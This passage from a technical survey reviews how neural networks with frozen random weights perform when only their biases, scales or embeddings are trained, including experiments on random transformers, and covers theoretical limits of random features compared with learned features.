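2. In a wide enough random layer, some set of n units will almost certainly have weights and biases very close to those of that network.
3. Very negative biases turn off all the other units, leaving only the matching ones.

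Here the biases only mask units. The widths are also enormous, as Williams and colleagues admit. To imitate a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, with an error of 0.05 per parameter, their formula requires about 8 trillion random units. This is partly because the proof divides the random layer into blocks of three and requires a block in which every parameter matches at once. Searching for the three units separately would take far fewer. They present the theorem as an existence proof that gives no useful estimate of how wide a network has to be in practice.

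Much smaller networks were enough in the experiments. One network with 32,000 hidden units used the same random weights for seven tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. The tasks were to recognize handwritten digits, items of clothing, and characters from the Japanese, Ethiopic, Vai, Osmanya and Kannada scripts. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on every task except the Japanese characters, where it did significantly worse. It had 32,000 trained parameters per task, compared with about 25 million for full training.

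Many hidden units responded strongly in only one or a few tasks. Units tended to have higher biases in the tasks where they were more active, as expected if the biases were turning off units not needed for a task.

All seven tasks use small grayscale images with ten classes, so they are a fairly easy test. On the clothing images, bias-trained networks were compared with fully trained networks that had the same number of trained parameters. The bias-trained networks did slightly worse at most sizes but better at the smallest. However, they were also much wider than the fully trained networks they were compared with.

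### Biases in recurrent networks

Williams and colleagues proved a similar result for recurrent networks. With a suitable starting state and biases, a wide enough random network can approximate any continuous dynamical system for a finite time, provided the system's states and inputs stay within a bounded region. Unlike a reservoir's readout, this network's readout is also random, so the biases have to change the dynamics.

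In one experiment, a network with only its biases trained received one coordinate of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and predicted its value 27 steps ahead. When the network had 1,024 units, its predictions explained more than 99% of the variance in the signal. When it used its own predictions as input, it drifted away from the true signal, as did a fully trained network.

Another network learned to move a simulated arm to six targets and also reached new targets reasonably well. Training took about 10,000 passes through the targets, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with the same number of trained parameters.

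### What biases and scales add to masking

Malach and colleagues showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, masking whole units is about as powerful as training a readout on random features. If biases and scales only masked units, they would have the same limits.

Williams and colleagues compared trained biases with trained masks on the same 10,000 random units, using MNIST digit recognition. The biases reached 93.4% accuracy and the masks 91.9%. The masks kept about 4,500 units, while the bias-trained network had about 6,200 units whose activity varied appreciably between images. These two sets of units overlapped more than chance would predict, but less than the sets from two separate runs of mask training. The difference in accuracy is small, and the masks were trained on a special schedule that may have affected which units they kept, but bias training apparently did not just reproduce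 the mask.

Bias training can also work with hardly any masking. If a unit is on, raising its bias by 0.1 adds 0.1 times its output weight to the network's output, whatever the input. For unit C, that is 0.03. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) used this in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* to show that an input influences bias training only through its activation code, the list of which units it turns on. While no unit turns on or off for any training example, bias training is ordinary linear regression with these on/off patterns as features.

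In a wide layer, each bias moves only a little, so few units cross the boundary. Chaudhari and Moura proved that the number of units that switch for a given input grows at most in proportion to the square root of the width, so the fraction approaches zero as the layer gets wider. In their experiment, 12.5% of units switched for a typical training input at a width of 256, compared with 1.4% at a width of 16,384. The widest network's predictions were within 1.5% of those from linear regression on the initial patterns. The experiment was very small, with 30 training examples and one hidden layer, but it shows that very wide networks with trained biases can behave like another kind of random-features model, in which training adjusts the contributions of random units without selecting among them.

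In narrower networks, biases can also change where units turn on. A mask on units keeps or removes a unit for all inputs, whereas a bias can keep it on for some inputs and off for others. This makes bias training more flexible than masking, but it cannot make a unit's response steeper than its random weights allow.

This limit may explain a failure in one of the recurrent experiments. Williams and colleagues trained biases to produce a particular nonlinear oscillation, and varied the typical size of the random recurrent weights. Training worked when the weights were large enough to sustain activity, at a spectral radius of about 1 or more. Below that, the network reproduced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks could start from small weights because training could enlarge them. Scales could also enlarge the weights in effect, since a scale of 2 is equivalent to doubling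 all the weights that feed into a unit.

Scales also let a network combine random units in any proportion, as in the x − y example. Both units in that example are always on, so biases alone could only have added a constant to the output. Frankle and colleagues found that when only scales and shifts were trained, many units were either always off or always on, while in fully trained networks many were on for 10% to 70% of inputs. The units that are always off are masked, and those that are always on act as linear units whose strength depends on their scales, much as in the proof by Giannou and colleagues. Giving all the remaining scales the same magnitude, as Zhou and colleagues did with masked weights, would show how much of the accuracy depends on these proportions and how much on masking and signs.

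## Transformers with frozen random layers

Zhong and Andreas trained only the parts of their transformers that turn text into numbers and back. They froze the layers in between, whereas Frankle and colleagues trained a few parameters inside every layer of a frozen network. Zhong and Andreas's method works on some tasks because the input to a transformer affects how information moves between positions in the text, so trained inputs can control what the frozen random weights compute.

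### Embedding, attention, MLP and unembedding

A transformer language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its embedding layer holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and another for every position. At each position, the model adds the token's list to the position's list to get the starting state. The length of each list is the model's width.

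Each layer after that has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary units, processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the state. At the end, the unembedding layer multiplies the state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

In an attention head, the query from the current position (with state x) and the key from each position up to that point (with state y) give a score,

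s(x, y) = xᵀW_QW_Kᵀy/√d,

where d is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A third matrix, W_V, converts each state into a value, and the head's output is the weighted sum of these values.

### Training only the embedding and unembedding layers

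In experiments published in 2024, Zhong and Andreas trained these two parts of small two-layer transformers on four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. The test used number pairs that were not in the training data.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, as in "a 1 b 2 c 3", then see one marker again and give its value.
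- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, starting from the last digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** judge whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses opens and closes correctly.

At a width of 1,024, the frozen layers contained 25.2 million parameters, while the trained layers contained between 90,000 and 627,000, depending on the task. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs and includes a fully trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for comparison.

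| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The wide random transformers solved every task. They beat the fully trained transformer of the same width on the parentheses task, though Zhong and Andreas attribute the trained model's lower score to poorly chosen training settings. The narrow random transformers did much worse than fully trained ones of the same width, most clearly on modular addition.

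Zhong and Andreas then left more of the 1,024-wide model untrained.

| Trained parts | Modular addition | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

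Training only the unembedding layer is equivalent to training a reservoir's readout, and it performed poorly. On modular addition, the readout fitted 47.9% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its 17.7% accuracy on the needle task is a small improvement over the roughly 13% expected from picking one of the values in the sequence at random. The 92.3% on parentheses is also weak, because a transformer whose attention only added up all the earlier positions reached 97.3%.

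At a width where training the embeddings and readout together solved all four tasks, training the readout alone solved none, although a wider random network would give the readout more features to combine. Like Frankle and colleagues' results for deep image classifiers, this counts against the view that random features need only a trained readout.

### How trained inputs steer frozen attention

In a random transformer, the product W_QW_Kᵀ in the attention score is fixed, but training the embeddings changes the states x and y.

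Suppose the product is a matrix with rows (0.5, −1.2) and (1.1, 0.4), and two earlier tokens, A and B, have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). For simplicity, this example leaves out the division by √d and the current token's attention to itself. If the current token's state is (1, 0), the scores for A and B are 0.5 and −1.2, and softmax gives A 85% of the weight. If training changes the current token's embedding to (−2.17, 0.99) and leaves the random matrix fixed, the scores become 0 and 3, and B gets 95% of the weight. Any other pair of scores is also possible, because the embedding that produces it is the solution to two equations with two unknowns.

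Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, used the same freedom to prove that one attention layer can approximate a broad class of functions without any trained weights. They place a soft prompt, a series of specially chosen lists of numbers, in front of the input x. Each list represents one known example, with input xᵢ and output yᵢ. The aim is to make the attention score for each example match the exponent of a Gaussian kernel, which is

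−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² − ‖x‖²/2h²,

where h sets how close an example must be to matter. The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two are a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and an attention score can match that exactly. Solving a set of linear equations gives a list with the right score and with yᵢ as its value. The head then outputs an average of the known outputs in which the nearest examples count most. It also attends to x itself, which is unwanted, so Hsu and Lai raise the scores of all the examples until this contribution is negligible.

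If the weights are random Gaussians and the layer is slightly wider than the input, the equations have a solution with probability one. The prompt needs one list for each example, so everything specific to the function is in the prompt. The frozen layer supplies only a general procedure for comparing inputs and averaging outputs.

### Induction heads and circular embeddings

Zhong and Andreas found that their random transformers solved some tasks with mechanisms already known from fully trained ones. In the needle task, a head in the first layer made each value attend to the marker before it, which added that marker to the value's state. A head in the second layer then made the final marker attend to the value whose state included the same marker. Researchers call this two-step mechanism an induction head, and it helps language models continue patterns from earlier in a text.

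In modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers from 0 to 198 in circles. A circle suits the task because adding two numbers corresponds to adding two angles, and a full turn returns to zero. Since random transformers can develop recognizable structure, Zhong and Andreas suggest using them to test interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### Subspace selection

A circle takes up only two of the 1,024 available dimensions. Zhong and Andreas propose that embedding-only training works by finding a low-dimensional subspace where the random layers already perform the required computation, and confining the model's states to it. They call this subspace selection.

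They ran the trained models on many inputs and measured how much of the variation in the states lay along the ten directions that captured the most. In modular addition, these directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3% at each stage. The computation was therefore spread over many units, and a mask that kept only a few of them would not isolate it. A mask on individual weights might still do so, because it can leave every unit active.

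Fully trained transformers also used few dimensions, sometimes fewer than random ones. In the needle task, the top ten directions accounted for 84% of the variation after the first layer of a fully trained model, compared with 30% in a random one. Zhong and Andreas explain this by showing that the tasks require few dimensions.

To check whether parentheses are balanced, for example, a transformer can count +1 for every opening parenthesis and −1 for every closing one. A head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the average of these values. A head in the next layer finds the position with the lowest average, choosing the latest one if there is a tie. The sequence is balanced if that is the final position and the average there is zero. For "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the lowest is at the third position and the sequence is unbalanced. The state needs only a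 few numbers, however long the sequence is.

Random and fully trained models differed more consistently in language modeling. In the last layer of a four-layer model, the top ten directions accounted for 32% of the variation when the layers were random and 18% when they were trained. Modeling ordinary text requires tracking many things at once, and the random transformers apparently had fewer usable dimensions for this.

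### Tasks that random transformers did poorly

One of these was memorizing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so each fact contained 9 bits of information. A fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 80.5% of the facts, and one with frozen random layers learned 4.5%. The random model had fewer trained parameters, but it also stored less information in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained model.

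They also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. The best random transformer, with a width of 512 and about 10 million trained parameters, reached a loss of 2.64, while full training reached 1.35. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, was about 14 for the random model and about 4 for the fully trained one, which is the uncertainty of choosing among that many equally likely tokens. A fully trained model with a width of only 32 and about 700,000 parameters did roughly as well as the random one. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they were repetitive and made little sense.

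In a third experiment, circuit imitation, Zhong and Andreas generated small target transformers with random weights and trained the embeddings of other random transformers to reproduce the targets' predictions. The targets had three layers and widths from 4 to 128 dimensions. The error rose sharply as the target width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. Fully trained transformers could imitate much wider targets, which supports the idea that random transformers are limited to computations that need few dimensions.

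Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, worked out how wide a random transformer has to be to imitate any target of a given size. They studied transformers with attention but no MLPs. Their proof uses the embeddings to encode the target's weights, so that the random layers reproduce both its attention patterns and its output. For a target with L layers, H heads per layer (at least two), d dimensions per head and a total width of w, a random transformer with the same numbers of layers and heads can do this exactly, with probability one, if its width is at least

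2H(Hᴸ − 1)d/(H − 1) + Hᴸw.

With three layers and two heads, as in the circuit-imitation experiment, the formula gives 352 dimensions for a target of width 16 and 704 for one of width 32. A random transformer of width 512 falls between the two, which roughly matches where Zhong and Andreas saw the error rise. The match may be partly luck, since their targets had MLPs and the formula gives a sufficient width, not necessarily the smallest.

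The required width grows exponentially with the number of layers. To imitate a target with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768, the size of a small language model from 2019, the random transformer needs a width of about 8 × 10¹⁵. Liu and colleagues also proved that any construction that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width greater than H^(L/2), which is about 3 million in this example. Trained embeddings can program a random transformer to do anything a small transformer can do, but the required width makes imitating a realistic language model this way impractical.

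### Depth makes random transformers worse

Zhong and Andreas's two-layer random transformers did better on TinyStories than their four-layer ones. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger drop with depth in decimal addition, where a random transformer's accuracy fell from 100% with 2 layers to 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16.

They blame a collapse like the one Jakub and Nica studied in ReLU networks, in which different inputs become more alike as they pass through random layers. In random transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the average covariance between the final states of different tokens rose from about 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32. When the states are nearly the same at every position, the unembedding layer has little information for distinguishing them.

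This collapse explains the failure of deep random transformers better than it explains the low-dimensional states of shallow ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that it also explains subspace selection, but in both modular addition and language modeling, Zhong and Andreas found the strongest concentration in the embeddings, before the states had passed through any random layer.

### Freezing attention or MLPs separately

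Dong and colleagues also froze one part of the transformer at a time, to find out which parts need training. They compared a standard transformer with three variants:

- **Frozen-QK** keeps W_Q and W_K at their random initial values and trains everything else, including W_V and the MLPs.
- **Frozen-MLP** keeps the MLPs random and trains everything else.
- **MixiT** replaces the attention weights themselves with a fixed random matrix for each head. Training changes everything except these matrices.

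Frozen-QK and MixiT both have random attention, but only Frozen-QK's can adapt to the text. Its attention scores depend on the states x and y, which training can change through the embeddings and through the values and MLPs of earlier layers. In MixiT, the output at position i is Σⱼ mᵢⱼW_Vyⱼ, where the weights mᵢⱼ are the same for every text.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
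| Retrieval (needle in a haystack) | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Decimal addition | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Wikitext, loss | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, loss | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Memorization, bits per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

The k-hop task chains several lookups together. In the sequence "adcada", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "d", and the earlier "d" is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". Frozen-QK did nearly as well as the standard transformer on this task and on retrieval. Dong and colleagues also found an induction head in a Frozen-QK model, so the head formed even though its query and key weights were never trained.

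MixiT failed at retrieval because the answer's position varies between inputs. In "a 1 b 2 c 3 b", the value that belongs to "b" is in the fourth position, and in "b 2 a 1 c 3 b" it is in the second. Attention has to depend on where "b" first appears, but MixiT uses the same attention weights for both sequences. Its accuracy of 11.2% is no better than picking one of the values at random.

Fixed weights do much less harm when the relevant information is always in the same place, as in decimal addition, or when its place hardly matters, as in judging whether a review is positive. Accuracy also depends on how varied the weights are. Zhong and Andreas's transformer that summed all earlier positions reached only 26.4% on decimal addition, while MixiT reached 100% with 64 heads in each of eight layers. The two models also differed in depth, but Dong and colleagues found that MixiT became more accurate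 on this task with more heads, probably because the trained MLPs then had more random mixtures to combine.

In language modeling, the differences look small partly because the table gives losses. Frozen-QK's perplexity was 34% higher than the standard transformer's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. MixiT's was more than two and a half times the standard transformer's on both. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive, which is fair for Fineweb-edu but overstates its performance on Wikitext. Frozen-QK also trained about 24% faster.

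For memorization, training the MLPs mattered most. Frozen-MLP learned 19% of the associations, compared with 69% for Frozen-QK and 67% for MixiT. The paper's text swaps the table's figures of 1.13 and 2.25 bits per trained parameter, but the accuracies and parameter counts confirm that the table is correct. Even Frozen-MLP stored more per trained parameter than Zhong and Andreas's random transformer, which stored 0.41 bits and had frozen attention weights as well.

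Dong and colleagues proved that one layer with frozen query and key weights can approximate any continuous function that maps a sequence of bounded inputs to outputs that each depend only on the current and earlier inputs. The proof treats each random head as a random feature and does not limit the number of heads needed. The proof does not extend to MixiT, because mixing with fixed weights is linear no matter how many fixed patterns are added.

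### Fixed attention and random layers in larger models

The language models in Dong and colleagues' main comparison were small, with 8 or 12 layers and a width of at most 1,024. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested fixed attention in models with 500 million parameters, trained on up to 15 billion tokens. One variant used trained weights to compute its queries and keys from random numbers that stayed the same for every text, so the queries and keys did not depend on the input.

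Perplexity on WikiText was 38.1 with standard attention and 84.8 with this fixed attention. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 22.9% to 1.3%. The model's larger size evidently did not compensate for attention that ignores the input.

Another variant computed the queries and keys in every layer directly from the token embeddings. Its attention depended on the text, but this was not enough by itself: its perplexity was 79.9, and its accuracy on LAMBADA was 3.3%. An induction head needs a key that includes information about the previous token, which a token's own embedding does not contain. In Frozen-QK, by contrast, the random query and key weights act on states that earlier layers have processed.

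Fixed attention did little harm when only some layers used it. Xue and colleagues alternated layers of fixed and standard attention, and the model reached a perplexity of 39.3 and an accuracy of 22.0% on LAMBADA. Perplexity rose to 45.8 when they replaced the fixed attention with an MLP, which cannot move information between positions. The fixed attention was therefore useful, although the standard attention made the largest difference.

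Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, took the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts and fixed each one to its average pattern halfway through training. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. In the smaller model, choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase. Fixing heads only after training raised perplexity by about 8%, evidently because the rest of the network needs time to adapt.

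The patterns did not have to be accurate. Li and colleagues tried five kinds in the smaller model, including one built from random preferences for certain positions and distances. The averages worked best, but with a quarter of the heads fixed, none of the five raised perplexity by more than 0.8%. Fixing these heads did not hurt retrieval either. After training on sequences with 8 pairs to look up, a model with fixed heads correctly answered 54.4% of questions about sequences with 64 pairs, compared with less than 30% for a model with ordinary attention. This is consistent with MixiT's failure because three-quarters of the heads in the fixed-head model could still respond to the input.

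Neither study froze random query and key weights, so they do not show whether Frozen-QK would do as well in a larger model. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested a much wider random transformer, with six frozen layers and a width of 5,376. On a copying task, its errors were 0.28 and 0.31 for two random draws, compared with 0.18 for six frozen layers of the same width from Gemma 4 31B, a trained language model. On addition, the errors were 0.38 for both draws and 0.21 for the trained layers. On predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule, the random transformer's training loss was still at chance after 50,000 steps.

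This seems to conflict with Zhong and Andreas's finding that much narrower random transformers scored perfectly on addition. The tasks and the trained parts may differ, but depth could also be responsible, since Dong and colleagues' random transformer added numbers perfectly with two layers and failed with eight.

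## The view that useful features must be learned

Training only the readout was not enough for Zhong and Andreas's random transformers or for Frankle and colleagues' deep image classifiers. Experiments like these do not show whether a much wider random network would have succeeded. For some simple functions, mathematicians have proved that no practical number of random features is enough, although a network learns these functions easily when its inner weights are also trained.

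### The lazy regime

Very wide networks can learn a task while hardly changing any of their weights. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the inner weights of unit i, and aᵢ is its readout weight. Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If every unit moves its own term by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by N·δ/√N = √N·δ, so δ only has to be 1/√N. In a layer of a million units, each term moves by a thousandth. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call this lazy training, a term they take from earlier work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach.

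When the weights move so little, a linear approximation describes the network accurately:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where θ is the list of all the weights and θ₀ holds their initial values. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends only on the input and the initial weights. Each of its entries is therefore a fixed random feature, and training only decides how much of each one to add.

The feature for a readout weight is the unit's activation. The feature for an inner weight, ignoring a constant factor, is the input that the weight multiplies if the ReLU unit is on, and zero if the unit is off. In the earlier three-unit network, unit C is on for the input (2, 1), so its inner weights have the features 2 and 1. Unit A is off, so its inner weights both have the feature 0. Researchers call a weighted sum of these inner-weight features the neural tangent model. With d inputs, it has d features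 per unit.

In 2018 and 2019, several groups used this approximation to prove that gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, objected that such proofs can explain only how networks learn functions that could already be learned with random features. They also gave such a proof, for networks with smooth activation functions that learn polynomials. The required width grows as (12d)^(12k²) for a polynomial of degree k, so the proof is useful only for very low degrees.

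Lazy training also depends on the scale of the output. If the network divides its sum by N instead of √N, moving every term by δ changes the output by only δ, so the units have to move much further. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, trained a network with each scaling to imitate a target made of two ReLU neurons. Both versions fitted the training data closely. The units' weights moved toward the directions of the two target neurons when the sum was divided by N, but stayed near their initial values when it was divided by √N.

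### A neuron that random features cannot imitate

Random features can fall short even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is w*·x, where x has d dimensions and w* has length 1. A single trained unit could match this target exactly. With r random features of the form wᵢ·x, a readout can produce only targets whose weight vectors are linear combinations of the wᵢ. On average, r random vectors capture a fraction r/d of the squared length of w*, so with r = d/2 the readout misses about half of it.

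That cost is modest, since d random features would be enough. For a ReLU neuron, Yehudai and Shamir proved that it can be exponential. Their inputs are lists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the target is ReLU(w*·x + b*), with weights of length d³ and a suitable bias of at most about 6d⁴. If a weighted sum of r random features has a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then with high probability

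r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where the uᵢ are the readout weights and c is a positive constant. The features can be random networks of any depth, provided that they begin with multiplication by a random matrix and their outputs are not exponentially large. A second theorem covers almost any features chosen before the target is known, including kernels, but proves only that at least one such neuron is out of reach.

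The proof uses a zigzag wave between −1 and 1. Each ReLU in a sum can change the slope once, so about 6d² ReLU neurons that share the direction w can add up to a long stretch of this wave, ψ(w·x). When w is long, the wave oscillates quickly, and waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. For cosine waves in ten dimensions, with weights of length 10 and directions 30° apart, the correlation is about 0.0000015.

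A fixed feature can't correlate strongly with many such waves at once. If a set of functions is uncorrelated, the squares of a feature's correlations with them add up to at most 1. The number of directions whose waves are nearly uncorrelated grows exponentially with d, so the feature's average squared correlation with a wave is exponentially small. Matching the wave then takes exponentially many features or exponentially large readout weights. The wave can be built from about 6d² ReLU neurons, so if modest sums of features could approximate every ReLU neuron, they could also approximate the wave. At least one of the neurons therefore can't be approximated this way. Because the random matrix has the same distribution in every direction, the same is true of neurons pointing in any direction.

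The theorem rules out precise imitation of the target neuron but not a rough approximation. With d = 10, the target's weights have length 1,000, so its output typically varies by hundreds or more. A mean squared error of 1/50 means being off by only about 0.14. For a neuron with weights of length 1, the error that the theorem rules out shrinks as a power of d. The theorem also does not rule out a moderate number of features working with enormous readout weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that this is impossible, and such weights would be hard to train anyway.

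Gradient descent can learn a single neuron because it can turn the d inner weights of one trainable unit toward w*, instead of relying on a random unit that already points in the right direction. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a theorem for smooth, bounded, increasing activation functions and weights of length 1. Under these conditions, with a number of examples proportional to d·log d, the training loss has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Yehudai and Shamir cite similar results for ReLU. Those results mostly leave out the bias, which is large in the hard neurons, but Yehudai and Shamir don't expect this to be a real obstacle.

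### Which polynomials random features can fit

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how well random features can fit arbitrary target functions when the inputs have d entries and are uniformly distributed on a sphere. If the number of random units is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), a trained readout can do no better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, even with unlimited data. The neural tangent model reaches degree ℓ + 1 with the same number of units, because it has d times as many trained parameters.

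Counting coefficients makes this plausible. A polynomial in 100 inputs has 5,151 coefficients at degree 2 and 176,851 at degree 3. A readout with fewer weights than the polynomial has coefficients can't set them all independently.

What a polynomial misses depends on the target. For a target φ(w*·x) with w* of length 1, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the error left by the best polynomial of degree ℓ as

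b_ℓ = Σ cₖ²/k!, summed over all k > ℓ,

where cₖ is the average of φ(G)·Heₖ(G) for a standard Gaussian G, and Heₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The table applies this to a ReLU neuron without a bias, with 100 inputs. Percentages are shares of the target's variance.

| Random units | Trained readout only | Neural tangent model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | degree 1, 27% left | degree 2, 3.3% left |
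| 10,000 to 1 million | degree 2, 3.3% left | degree 3, 3.3% left |
| 1 million to 100 million | degree 3, 3.3% left | degree 4, 1.4% left |

The theorem is exact only as d approaches infinity, and it gives little information about numbers near the ends of each range. But it shows that random features approximate this gentle neuron fairly well and then improve very slowly as more are added. A readout needs more than 100 million random units to reduce the error from 3.3% to 1.4%.

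The number of training examples imposes a similar limit. If d is the number of inputs to the network, then with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, even infinitely many random features fit only a polynomial of degree ℓ. For 100 inputs, fitting a polynomial of degree 2 therefore takes at least on the order of 10,000 examples. Gradient descent can learn a neuron with a smooth activation from on the order of d·log d examples, and d·log d is about 460 for 100 inputs.

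Random features do much worse on targets with no low-degree part. Ghorbani and colleagues tried a target that adds the squares of half the inputs and subtracts the squares of the other half. With 20 to 100 inputs, a readout on random features did no better than always predicting the average. The neural tangent model learned this target but failed on a sum of cubic terms, xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ. Ghorbani and colleagues then drew random weights from a distribution suited to the cubic target, with each unit connected to a single input. A trained readout on those units did much better than predicting the average.

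Inputs spread evenly over a sphere are a hard case, since no direction is more informative than another. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so random features may need far fewer units for them than these formulas suggest.

### A worked case with 450 inputs

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compared readout training, the neural tangent model and full training on quadratic targets, using units that square their sums. In a simple case worked out from their formulas, there are 450 Gaussian inputs and the target is the sum of the squares of 45 of them, minus that sum's average. The table gives the share of the target's variance that each method leaves unexplained with unlimited data.

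| Units | Readout only | Readout only, weights drawn on the 45 relevant inputs | Neural tangent model | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 99% | 50% | 82% | 0% |
| 225 | 97% | 17% | 28% | 0% |
| 450 | 95% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary random unit spreads its weights over all 450 inputs, so most of what it measures is irrelevant. A readout on such units never gets below 90% as long as the number of units stays proportional to the number of inputs. On the order of 450² units would be enough to fit any quadratic function.

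The neural tangent model can fit the target only in the directions that its random weights span. With 225 units, the weights span half of the 450 dimensions, and this half is random rather than chosen for its importance to the target. With 450 units, they span all the dimensions, and the error disappears. Full training instead finds the most important directions, which takes only 45 units here. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent finds this solution in the limit of very small steps and long training.

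Much of the gap between random and learned features comes from the distribution of the random weights. If someone already knew which inputs mattered, 450 random units with a trained readout would explain 91% of the variance. In most problems nobody knows this in advance, so the network has to learn it through training.

### What one large gradient step adds

A single step of gradient descent can be enough to find the relevant direction. Ba and colleagues took one step on the inner weights of a random two-layer network, then fitted the readout by ridge regression on new examples. They showed that the step changes the weights of unit i by approximately

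η · k · aᵢ · v,

where η is the step size, k is a constant, aᵢ is the unit's random initial readout weight, and v is the average of y·x over the training examples. All units move along the same line, by different amounts. The new weight matrix is therefore the old random matrix plus a rank-one part, the product of one column and one row.

The vector v is informative because each input shifts v in that input's direction, in proportion to the correct output y. If y depends on only one direction in the input and increases along it on average, v points roughly in that direction.

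In the setting Ba and colleagues study, where the numbers of inputs, units and examples grow in proportion, neither fixed random features nor the neural tangent model can beat the best linear predictor. A small gradient step improves on the random features but still can't beat that predictor, and it leaves every singular value of the weight matrix except the largest almost unchanged. A large step, which changes the matrix by about as much as its initial size, can beat it. When the activation and the target were both erf, a smooth S-shaped function, the error fell in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. With tanh for both, the error also fell below that of the best linear predictor. The proof covers only certain pairs of activation and target, and other targets probably need more than one step.

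Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, analyzed what the resulting units compute. They model the trained layer as

F = W + r·u·vᵀ/√d,

where W is random, r is the strength of the learned part, v is now scaled to length √d, and the list u gives the relative amount by which each unit moved. If κ is the input's component along v, unit i receives the sum wᵢ·x + r·uᵢ·κ. For a given κ, the random term behaves like Gaussian noise that differs from unit to unit. Averaging over many units removes the noise and leaves a smooth nonlinear function of κ. In all other directions, the readout can still produce only linear functions.

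The random initial readout weights are also useful here, because they determine how far each unit moves and therefore how steeply it responds to κ. Units with uᵢ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2 give the readout three differently shaped curves. If every uᵢ were the same, the readout would have only two functions of κ to combine. Many different values give it a large set of random features of the single number κ, and approximating a function of one number takes relatively few features. The network still relies on random features, but training has reduced the problem from d dimensions to one.

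In a simulation with 2,000 inputs and a tanh target, Cui and colleagues plotted the network's output along the target's direction. Without the gradient step, the plot was a straight line. After a step that used 5,000 examples, it closely followed the tanh curve. By their formula, the cosine of the angle between v and the true direction is 0.84 after this step, and 20,000 examples would raise it to 0.95. They derived their formulas with a non-rigorous method from physics, but the predicted errors match simulations closely. One step of this size can learn only one direction, even if the target depends on several.

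### An advantage under every input distribution

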